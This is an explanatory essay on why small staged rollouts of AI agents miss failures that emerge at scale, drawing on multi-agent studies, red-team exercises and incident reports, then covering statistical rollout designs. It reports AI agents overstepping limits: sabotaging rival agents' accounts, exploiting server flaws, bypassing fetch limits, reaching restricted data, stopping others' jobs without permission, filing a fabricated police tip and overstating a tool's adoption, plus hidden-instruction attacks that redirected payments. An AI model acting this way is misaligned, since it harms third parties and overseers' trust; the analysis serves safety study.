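Agents in the previous experiments influenced one another's choices, but agents can also harm each other by using up a resource they all need. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this in three games with groups of 4 to 256 agents. Following instructions to favour either itself or the group, each model wrote a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program that played 20 rounds.

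In the public-goods game, each agent has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. If all contribute, each ends the round with two units instead of one. But a contributor gets back only half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, and about 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64, so the incentive to keep the unit grows with group size.

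In the shared-resource game, each agent takes either a modest share of a stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest share, half the stock remains and it grows back to its full size, but if everyone takes double, the stock runs out permanently. In the third game, collective risk, everyone gets a bonus if at least half the group contributes.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in the shared-resource game with four agents, even when all four had selfish instructions. With 64 agents, they achieved only about half of the possible benefit, even when every agent had instructions to favour the group. Strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini with the same instructions did well at every group size. Willis and colleagues don't establish why Gemini's strategies failed, but a hypothetical rule shows how cooperation can fail as a group grows. Suppose an agent restrains itself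 only if all the others did so in the previous round, and each of the others independently does so 95% of the time. This condition is met 86% of the time with three others, but only 4% of the time with 63.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could change their agent's model and instructions and tended to copy more successful users. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

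| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of four playing the shared-resource game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini. An operator who chose a model by its success in small groups could therefore pick the one that fails in large groups. The games are simple and real users don't switch models so freely, so the percentages can't be used to predict outcomes in a real service. But the effect went in the same direction in all three games, which is still a reason for caution.

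Agents with real tools can exhaust a resource much faster. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent had a sensible reason to send requests often, and a single agent doing so might have caused no trouble.

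Crowding can happen even when agents make only one request at a time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B could handle two. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten agents that A rejected then all chose B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The jobs took four rounds, although two would have been enough if the agents had split between the servers.

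In another test, server A had just recovered from a failure, and nine agents saw a record of a successful request there. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs.

All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A, so the servers completed six jobs when they could have completed eight. With six agents or fewer, the same choice would have left no jobs unfinished. A trial that small would therefore have shown well-informed agents making good use of the recovered server.

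### When each user has an agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more realistic work, in which each agent served a different user. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Their agents could message each other and decide whose work mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, the agents achieved 30% of the best possible result on average, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%.

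Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet, the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. GPT and Qwen agents also often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which Opus 5 agents never did.

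Adding an agent to lead the team improved results at every team size for the computing budget, but made little difference for shared food orders and bookings where only the leader could check out. In those tasks, agents often completed the order before reading messages about what other users wanted. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams got the request right in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they simply tried again.

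In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent. So separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent. But the researchers could change every agent's instructions, and an operator can't do that when some of the agents belong to other companies.

### Teams with a shared goal

Agents can also fail together when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. Both had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents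 had to choose between saving more lives and staying within budget.

Teams tended to favour money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An operator therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

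The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes that a problem is somebody else's job. Team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. The same behaviours explained the news results less well.

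Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety goals and make one programmer responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues' results show that a company that first tries a single agent and later expands to a team can't assume the safety results will carry over. They compared one agent with nine, so whether a team of 90 would be worse is unknown from their results.

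Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game over 12 hours. As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes into the shared program, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by working in separate files, and only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with much shared work.

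Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If each agent independently has a 60% chance of choosing that name, an agent tested alone will never clash with another over it, two agents will clash 36% of the time, and at least two agents in a group of thirty almost certainly will.

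Differences in what agents know can affect a group's decisions more than differences in their ideas. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer and the facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had failed either to share the facts or to give them enough weight.

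### Agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic's most alarming experiment used only three agents, all copies of the same model. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, but didn't tell it about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real deployments.

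How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, often after apologising and asking a human to decide. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or did not end within the four hours. Greater ability didn't always mean more restraint, since Mythos 5 agents often locked out their rivals before making peace.

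A small rollout stage would rarely create such a conflict. Suppose three people have access to the same server. If the rollout gives agents to a random 1% of users, the chance that at least two of the three have one is about 0.03%. If it gives agents to 50% of users, that chance rises to 50%. The operator could find the problem earlier by giving all three people agents at once, with deliberately conflicting instructions.

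### How far the results carry over

Some of these findings are dated. The naming-game results come from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best, and newer models resist herding better and settle conflicts more often. But some group effects persist in newer models. In Ezaki and colleagues' tests, agents running on recent models crowded onto one server, and the team in the sepsis study did worst with the most capable model.

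The simplicity of the games is a more serious limit. A choice between two letters has no right answer, so an agent has little reason to resist the group. An agent with a real job can check a document or ask its user, so it may be harder to sway. But real tools also let agents do things that the games don't allow, such as sending millions of requests or disabling accounts. The most realistic experiments used at most 80 agents, so they provide little direct evidence about populations of thousands.

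Most of the experiments also used copies of one model, while a real population would include several models and many kinds of users. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents did, but still to act more alike than people do in the same situation. Superficial variety may not help much, since Hashemi and colleagues' agents followed each other despite having different personalities and musical tastes.

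Even a small difference between agents can help if it affects the relevant choice. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread themselves across the two servers and completed more jobs when the agents in a group had different numbers than when they all had the same one. Agents working for different customers would have different files and histories, which might have a similar effect.

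Variety in goals can make matters worse, though. The three agents that sabotaged each other were copies of the same model and came into conflict only because of their instructions. A broad release brings in more customers with conflicting wishes and more variety in how their agents respond. According to Quadir, the group-size researchers see populations of mixed models and agents in realistic networks as next steps.

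## Strangers, attackers and institutions that a small trial does not meet

In most of the experiments on group size, the researchers controlled every agent. Agents on general release also deal with shops, fraudsters, charities and public offices, and those they encounter during a trial are an unusual selection. Some take part by invitation, such as a partner company that has agreed to the test. Many don't know they are dealing with software, and fraudsters who haven't heard of the product won't try to exploit it. Once the agents are common, all of these parties can learn how the agents behave and adapt to them. An operator that runs a trial with a random 1% of its users can still learn little about this adaptation, because the sample represents the users but not the outsiders their agents will later deal with.

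### When an attack becomes worth its cost

Suppose a criminal would have to spend $50,000 to develop a way of defrauding a certain agent, and would then gain $2 from each agent affected. The attack breaks even at 50,000/2 = 25,000 agents. If the full population is 1,000,000, the criminal's sum looks like this:

| Stage | Agents | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
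| 2.5% | 25,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,950,000 |

An attack that costs C and yields v per agent in a population of N becomes profitable when the exposure share passes C/(vN). Below that share, the operator may see no fraud, however long the stage lasts, because criminals have little reason to attack. The clean record therefore does not show how well the agent would resist an attack.

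Cheaper attacks appear earlier in a rollout. If the cost falls to $5,000, the threshold drops to 0.25% and the 1% stage is already worth attacking. AI tools that make attacks cheaper could therefore make small stages more informative. The threshold also falls if each agent is worth more to an attacker, and a single agent with access to a company's bank account might repay the whole $50,000. A criminal can also profit from every product that shares the weakness. If ten companies build on the same model and each gives its agent to 10,000 people, there are 100,000 targets, but each company sees only its own small trial.

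A criminal who has a working method at the 5% stage may still hold it back. The $50,000 is already spent, so the choice is between $100,000 now and $2 million at full release, and an attack now would probably lead the operator to fix the weakness. Waiting is more profitable on average if the weakness has more than a 5% chance of still being open at full release. Competition from other criminals shortens the wait. Hobbyists and security researchers don't make this calculation and often try to break a new product in its first week, so some attackers do appear during a small stage.

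### Businesses that have not yet adapted

Honest businesses will also adjust to agents if doing so is profitable. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. A customer's agent searched a catalogue, messaged businesses, received offers and paid. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors, and the markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

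The researchers scored each purchase as

V × F − P,

where V is twice the average price of what the customer wants, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. A customer who wants a meal that costs $20 on average gains $22 from the right meal at $18, and loses $18 on the wrong one.

When the search returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain close to the maximum possible. With 100 search results instead of three, that gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market.

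A solo test would have found both faults, since a tester can hand one agent a long list or three offers in a row. It would also have shown how the agents respond to dishonest sellers. The researchers wrote business descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the dishonest business. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist better.

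Neither a solo test nor this market could show how businesses would respond to the agents' habits, because nobody in the market learned from earlier sales. Bansal and colleagues expect that a strong preference for the first offer could start an arms race over speed. In an invented example, three restaurants share 1,000 customers a month equally and earn $10 from each. A faster reply system costs $200 a month and would raise one restaurant's share of the customers who use agents from a third to 80%. Each agent user would then bring that restaurant an extra $4.67 a month on average, so the system would pay for itself, and the race might begin, once 43 customers (4.3%) use agents.

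At a 1% stage there are ten such customers, and no restaurant buys the system. The agents' haste does their users little harm, because the first offer is as likely to be good as any other. At 20%, all three restaurants have a reason to buy. Once they all have the system, none has an advantage over the others, and each has $200 a month less to spend on food. Nobody in this example has cheated, but the restaurants' calculation has the same form as the criminal's. Sellers' software may also learn to avoid price cuts, as it may have done at German petrol stations.

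### Friendly counterparties

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees for a market in which AI agents traded real goods on their behalf, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

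Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In those runs, participants with Opus each completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Across all four runs, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost a participant roughly an eighth of the price.

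The participants didn't notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred Haiku's results. An operator who relied on user satisfaction during a trial would have missed the gap. Anthropic could measure the gap only because it had sold the same things several times with different agents.

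The mixed runs resemble a canary release of Opus, and they show how interference can make a new version look better than it is. Sellers with Opus earn $2.68 more, and buyers with Opus save $2.45. If everybody had Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving the price about 23 cents higher than if everybody had Haiku, so an operator who promised both benefits to everybody would be wrong. Most of the measured price advantage came at the expense of people with the weaker agent. The extra deals could be a real gain, unless the Opus agents had reached the best bargains first.

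This price gap could arise only when the counterparty used a different agent. A scripted conversation with a single agent might well have produced the other failures. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another made up a story about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

The market was also unusually friendly. One participant wanted his agent to be nice because the others were his coworkers. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents working among corporations may face very different incentives. Some companies might design their offers to attract agents' attention, as online shops now do with people. The good results are therefore evidence that agents can trade on behalf of colleagues, but only weak evidence about how they would trade with strangers.

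Even a polite reply from an outsider can set off a failure. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents share a chat and work towards common goals. Asked to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded it as a sign that the tool was useful and repeated this in later messages. By the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A test that ended after one canned rejection would have missed most of this, because the claim grew as the agents repeated it in their notes.

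### Inviting people to attack

An operator can ask people to attack its agents before criminals find it profitable to do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues did this in February 2026 with six agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, a lasting memory and an email account, and could talk to people and sometimes other agents on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

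Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret, a made-up password, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. After she did, it reset the account and lost access to its mail, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone. The agent had checked with her twice, but it should have checked with its owner, whom the account was there to serve.

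That failure required someone other than the owner, as did those in which agents believed impostors or gave private information to strangers. Failures in which unsafe practices spread from one agent to another required at least two agents. But an owner could have found some faults alone. One agent kept answering emails it had already answered because it hadn't been told when to stop. The owner could have discovered this within an hour by testing the agent on a mailbox with a few messages.

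Agents also made some correct decisions for poor reasons. Kozobarich describes a case from the study in which two agents correctly rejected a manipulation attempt. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have taken over, and each treated the other's agreement as extra confirmation. This case would have counted as a success in a trial that measured only outcomes.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, but they don't estimate how common they are. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. A company that follows this advice should see fewer of these failures, but a company whose agent answers the public can't follow it completely.

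Six agents were enough because the researchers did not need to make a profit. Having researchers act as attackers is the best available substitute for the real attackers that a small trial lacks, but a small team can miss tricks that a larger group would find. Suppose one person in a thousand would think of a particular trick. A team of twenty has about a 2% chance of including such a person. If 10,000 strangers try to attack the system after its release, at least one of them will almost certainly think of the trick, and can then tell the rest.

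### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

A rollout stage protects later users only if the operator notices a failure before the stage ends. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several failures that the company had noticed late. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data without permission, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

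In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

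Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched the website's records and found it marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The spam label kept a false lead away from detectives, but as a result no detective asked where the tip had come from. An operator may get no complaints about a misbehaving agent when the counterparty has good defences.

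An ordinary rollout with two weeks each at 1%, 5% and 25% reaches full release on day 43. If a failure occurred on the first day and took 72 days to find, the operator would discover it a month after full release. Allowing 72 days at each of the three stages would take about seven months.

Some failures take even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed, from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for the evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review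 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

These were tests and internal work, and a company may watch a product launch more closely. But Anthropic could read the transcripts of its own tests, while an operator may have no right to read what a customer's agent did. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a failure that has already happened will be noticed within a typical stage. The operator needs to know how long it takes to detect failures, which it could measure by planting a few harmless ones and counting the days until somebody reports them.

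None of these failures needed a large group of agents, unlike the attack on Hugging Face. A solo test would have caught the false tip if someone had thought to include an imitation tip form. Haiku 4.5 was not a new model in July, since it had haggled over Anthropic employees' belongings seven months earlier. A model can have a long record in one kind of work and still fail the first time it deals with an unfamiliar institution. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents a repeat, but those evaluations will no longer involve real websites.

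### Institutions that have to read everything

A tip line that can handle an occasional false tip would become useless if it received a thousand a day. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have had a milder version of this problem. For several years the project paid people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless text produced with AI and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

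The curl project was receiving about two reports a week, and each one occupied three or four of the seven people on its security team for half an hour to three hours. If a report takes three people an hour each, the team spends 20 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 60 hours when 5% are. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none of them described a security flaw. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

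AI was only part of the cause, since most of the bad reports in 2025 were not obviously machine-written, and people had submitted the obviously machine-written ones through their own accounts. AI tools have also helped curl. In 2025, one researcher used them to compile a list of suspected faults that led to dozens of fixes. But the case shows that a small institution is easy to overload when a report that takes a minute to write takes an afternoon to check.

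No single company's trial would have revealed this. Suppose the team can handle 20 reports a month and already gets 8. One company's agent would send the project 100 reports a month at full release to a million users, but at the 1% stage it sends one. The team reaches its limit when the company's rollout reaches 12%. If three companies with similar agents each run a 5% stage, the team gets 15 extra reports and falls behind, though each company has sent only five and cannot see the others' reports. The extra work falls on volunteers who are nobody's customers, so it doesn't appear in any of the companies' measurements. The volunteer who deleted the OpenAI agents' pages from a German wiki was in a similar position.

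Institutions also adapt, sometimes in ways that disadvantage careful users. A company that tested a bug-hunting agent on curl in 2024 would have found a project that welcomed reports from strangers and paid for good ones. By February 2026, curl no longer offered rewards, even for good reports.

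## Rollout designs that measure interaction

Many of the failures in the earlier cases grow with the number of agents, and a staged rollout deliberately changes that number, so an operator can treat the rollout as an experiment on exposure. The operator compares results at several stages, estimates how harm changes with the exposure share p, and uses the trend to predict the effects of full release, rather than checking only whether the 5% stage was safe. This is the best way to address the failures in those cases, and statisticians have developed it far enough to identify its drawbacks.

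Internet companies already collect the necessary data. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) cites a count of more than 5,000 experiments a year at LinkedIn, all rolled out gradually.

### Testing for interference between stages

If users don't affect one another, the gap in results between users with and without the new version should stay about the same at every stage. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test. In an example from the paper, LinkedIn improved the member information that advertisers use to choose their audience. At a small stage, the few members with better information were easier to target and saw more advertisements than other members. As more members received the improvement, the total advertising budget barely grew, so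 the gap shrank. An operator who relied on the early gap would have overestimated the effect of full release.

The simpler version of the test compares two stages:

1. Pair each user who had the new version at both stages with a similar user who had it at neither.
2. Calculate the gap within each pair at each stage, and how much the average gap changed between stages.
3. In each pair, swap the two stages' results or leave them alone, at random, and recalculate the change. Repeat this many times.
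4. Count how often the random swaps produce a change at least as large as the real one.

Suppose there are ten pairs and the gap shrinks by the same amount in all of them. Random swaps would make all ten gaps move in the same direction only 2 times in 1,024, so interference is a much better explanation than chance.

LinkedIn runs this test after the 25% stage, using the 10% stage for comparison. The test assumes that effects don't carry over from one stage to the next and that outside events affect all users equally. Agents that keep notes could easily break the first assumption. Han and colleagues also offer a test without these assumptions. It checks whether users whose own version stayed the same had larger changes in their results when more of their contacts received the new version. The operator has to guess which contacts matter, but a wrong guess makes the test less sensitive without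 causing false alarms.

Neither test would detect harm that falls equally on everybody. In the opening section's example of a shared resource, the gap between the versions stayed the same and all users were equally exposed to the overload. To find such harm, the operator has to track the average across all users, including those without the new version.

### Choosing between explanations

Even when the test finds interference, the operator still doesn't know its cause or how bad it will be at full release. Boyarsky and colleagues use the rollout stages to choose between possible explanations. Their example is a website that raises the minimum bid in some of its advertising auctions, which leads advertisers to bid differently in other auctions too. In a simple model, the result of an auction at a given stage is

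Y = α + τZ + ηN + random error,

where α is the auction's normal result, Z is 1 if it has the new minimum bid and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of competing auctions that have it. The direct effect is τ, and η is the effect of each competing auction. Analysts may disagree about which auctions compete, and each definition gives a different N and so a different model.

Boyarsky and colleagues fit each model to all stages except one, then predict the stage they left out. They repeat this for every stage and choose the model with the smallest average squared error. In their simulations, this method did better than the alternatives they tried.

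A simplified example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the number of harmful events per 10,000 tasks, averaged over all users, is 1 before the release, 1.5 at 10% exposure, 3 at 20% and 9 at 40%. In a proportional model, harm rises in proportion to p because each agent adds load. In a pair model, it rises with p² because pairs of agents cause it. Fitted to the first three figures, the proportional model predicts 4.8 events at 40% exposure, while the pair model predicts the actual figure of 9. Fitted to all four, the proportional model predicts 21 events at full release and the pair model predicts 51.

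But the method can only choose among explanations somebody has proposed. Two models can also make nearly the same predictions for every stage of a small rollout and still make different predictions for full release.

### Extending the curve to full release

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) presents a method that doesn't require the operator to know who affects whom. It assumes that a user's result depends on the combined effects of groups of at most β users. For a chat feature that serves groups of up to five people, β might be 5. If the operator gives the new version to a randomly chosen fraction p of users, the probability that all k members of a particular group have it is about pᵏ. The average result across all users is therefore a polynomial in p of degree at most β.

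A polynomial of degree β requires β + 1 measurements, including one before the release. Suppose that single agents and pairs cause all the harm, so the curve is a quadratic and three measurements are enough. With stages at 0, 5% and 10%, the predicted rate at full release is

171 × (rate at 0) − 360 × (rate at 5%) + 190 × (rate at 10%).

The 190, for example, comes from

(1 − 0)(1 − 0.05) / [(0.10 − 0)(0.10 − 0.05)] = 0.95/0.005.

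If the rates are 2, 2.6 and 3.4 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, the predicted rate is 342 − 936 + 646 = 52 per 10,000. The early rates don't look alarming, but the method correctly predicts a 26-fold rise in harm.

The difficulty is that the large weights also multiply measurement errors. If the errors at the three stages are independent and about the same size, the error in the prediction is larger by a factor of

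√(171² + 360² + 190²) ≈ 440.

Wider stages need much smaller weights. The table assumes a typical error of 0.1 events per 10,000 tasks at each stage.

| Stages | Weights | Growth in error | Prediction for full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5%, 10% | 171, −360, 190 | 440-fold | 52 ± 44 |
| 0, 25%, 50% | 3, −8, 6 | 10-fold | 52 ± 1 |

Measuring a rate of 2.6 with an error of 0.1 already takes about 2.6 million tasks. The narrow stages would need about 1,800 times as much data to match the precision of the wide ones. The operator therefore gets a useful prediction only after exposing a large share of users. In this example, the harm rate at the 50% stage is already 17, about a third of its final level.

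The estimate becomes much noisier when it has to account for larger groups. Cortez and colleagues show that, with evenly spaced stages, its variance grows roughly as (β/p)^(2β), where p is the widest stage. Halving that stage doubles the typical error if only single agents matter, quadruples it for pairs, and multiplies it by 32 for groups of five. Setting β too low makes the estimate steadier but leaves out the effects of larger groups. Cortez and colleagues generally recommend choosing a lower β when in doubt, but an operator worried about large groups could underestimate the danger by following that advice.

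More data doesn't remove errors caused by outside events. If a public holiday lowers the harm rate by 0.1 during the 5% stage, the prediction for full release rises by 36. Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for such changes by using data on people the rollout has not yet affected, but there may be none when all users depend on one server or market.

The method also generally excludes thresholds, as Cortez and colleagues acknowledge. Among the office agents discussed earlier, which pass on a habit of skipping safety checks, the habit can spread widely once exposure passes 25%. In a service with a million users, an average of 6.25 agents would have the habit at the 5% stage and 16.7 at the 10% stage. A quadratic through these exact figures predicts about 920 affected agents at full release, but the epidemic model predicts about 980,000. Better measurements wouldn't help, because the curve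 below the threshold doesn't show the jump. Counting secondary cases can give a much better warning at the same stages because it uses information about how the habit spreads.

### Full release in a closed region

An operator can also test full exposure on a small scale by giving the system to everyone in one region and nobody elsewhere. This measures the effect directly, so the operator doesn't have to extrapolate from lower levels of exposure. It works best where people deal mainly with their neighbours, or where businesses compete only locally, as petrol stations do in an isolated town.

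The interactions a regional trial captures depend on which resources and contacts lie inside the region. Suppose the number of harmful events per 10,000 tasks is 1 + 50p, where p is the share of a resource's users who have agents, and the trial gives agents to every user in a region with 1% of the country's users. If the agents compete for a local resource, such as appointments at the region's clinics, the trial would record 51 events, the same as a national release. If they compete for places on a national booking site, they make up 1% of its users, and the trial would record 1.5.

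Contacts across the region's border weaken the result in a similar way. In the office-agent example, R is 4 when all of an agent's contacts run the new system. If a fifth of them are outside the region, R is 3.2, and a large outbreak still reaches about 95% of the region's agents. If four-fifths are outside, R is 0.8 and the habit dies out. Cortez and colleagues note that many networks have no clear clusters, and that standard estimates become more biased as more links cross between groups.

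LinkedIn's Budget-split system creates artificial closed markets for advertising experiments by dividing the marketplace in half. It compares the new version in one half with the old version in the other. Han and colleagues report that the system can run only one experiment at a time, so teams wait weeks for a turn. LinkedIn therefore uses the interference test to decide which experiments need Budget-split most.

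A closed region is smaller than the full population, and size mattered in both the simulated stock market and Google's outage of June 2025. Criminals may also not bother to attack a product that only one town uses.

One region is also only one trial, however many agents it has, like a single world in the song-recommendation experiment. An operator would learn more from twenty towns, with five each at 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% exposure. But people in the fully exposed towns would bear the full harm, so the operator needs a quick way to stop the rollout.

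### Early-warning signals

As some systems approach a threshold, they recover more slowly from small disturbances and their ordinary fluctuations grow. Ecologists look for both warning signs in lakes and fisheries at risk of collapse.

The two signs have the same cause. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains after each time step, while new random disturbances with variance σ² keep arriving. The variance of the fluctuations is then

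σ²/(1 − a²).

This is 1.3σ² when a is 0.5, 5.3σ² when a is 0.9, and about 50σ² when a is 0.99. At a = 1, disturbances no longer fade.

For the habit that spreads between office agents, *R* corresponds to *a*. A burst of 100 affected agents shrinks to about one after 5 rounds of transmission at the 10% stage, but takes about 21 rounds to do so at the 20% stage. The variance in chain length rises from about 2 to about 100 between those stages. An operator who tracked either the number of rounds or the variance would have good reason to stop at 20%, before the threshold at 25%.

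An overloaded server may show no such sign by itself. In the earlier example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, programs retry only after a fault. On a normal day, there are no retries and the load is 700 requests a second at every stage, so its fluctuations don't change as the rollout grows.

The operator can estimate the threshold while the rollout is still small by causing a brief fault on purpose and measuring how quickly the backlog clears. While retries continue, the capacity left for clearing it is 1,000 − 700(1 + 2p) requests a second. This is 300 before the release, 230 at the 5% stage and 160 at the 10% stage, so the same backlog takes almost twice as long to clear at 10% as before the release. A straight line through the three figures reaches zero at p ≈ 21%, which is the true threshold.

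Other thresholds give no warning even when an operator tests for one. In the earlier example, where agents copy a shortcut only when two or more of their contacts use it, a single case disappears within a week at every exposure share, including full release. Small disturbances don't fade more slowly as exposure rises, so an operator can't use them to predict what a large one would do.

Monitoring agents individually can also miss the danger, as it probably would have with the fast traders in the 2010 flash crash. Rollout steps can also be too large. An operator who goes directly from 10% to 50% skips the range in which the office agents' behavior would have shown the danger most clearly.

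These signals will also produce false alarms, since fluctuations can grow just because new users bring more varied work. They are still worth tracking because a false alarm only pauses the rollout, but their absence is weak evidence that the next stage is safe.

### Simulating the full population

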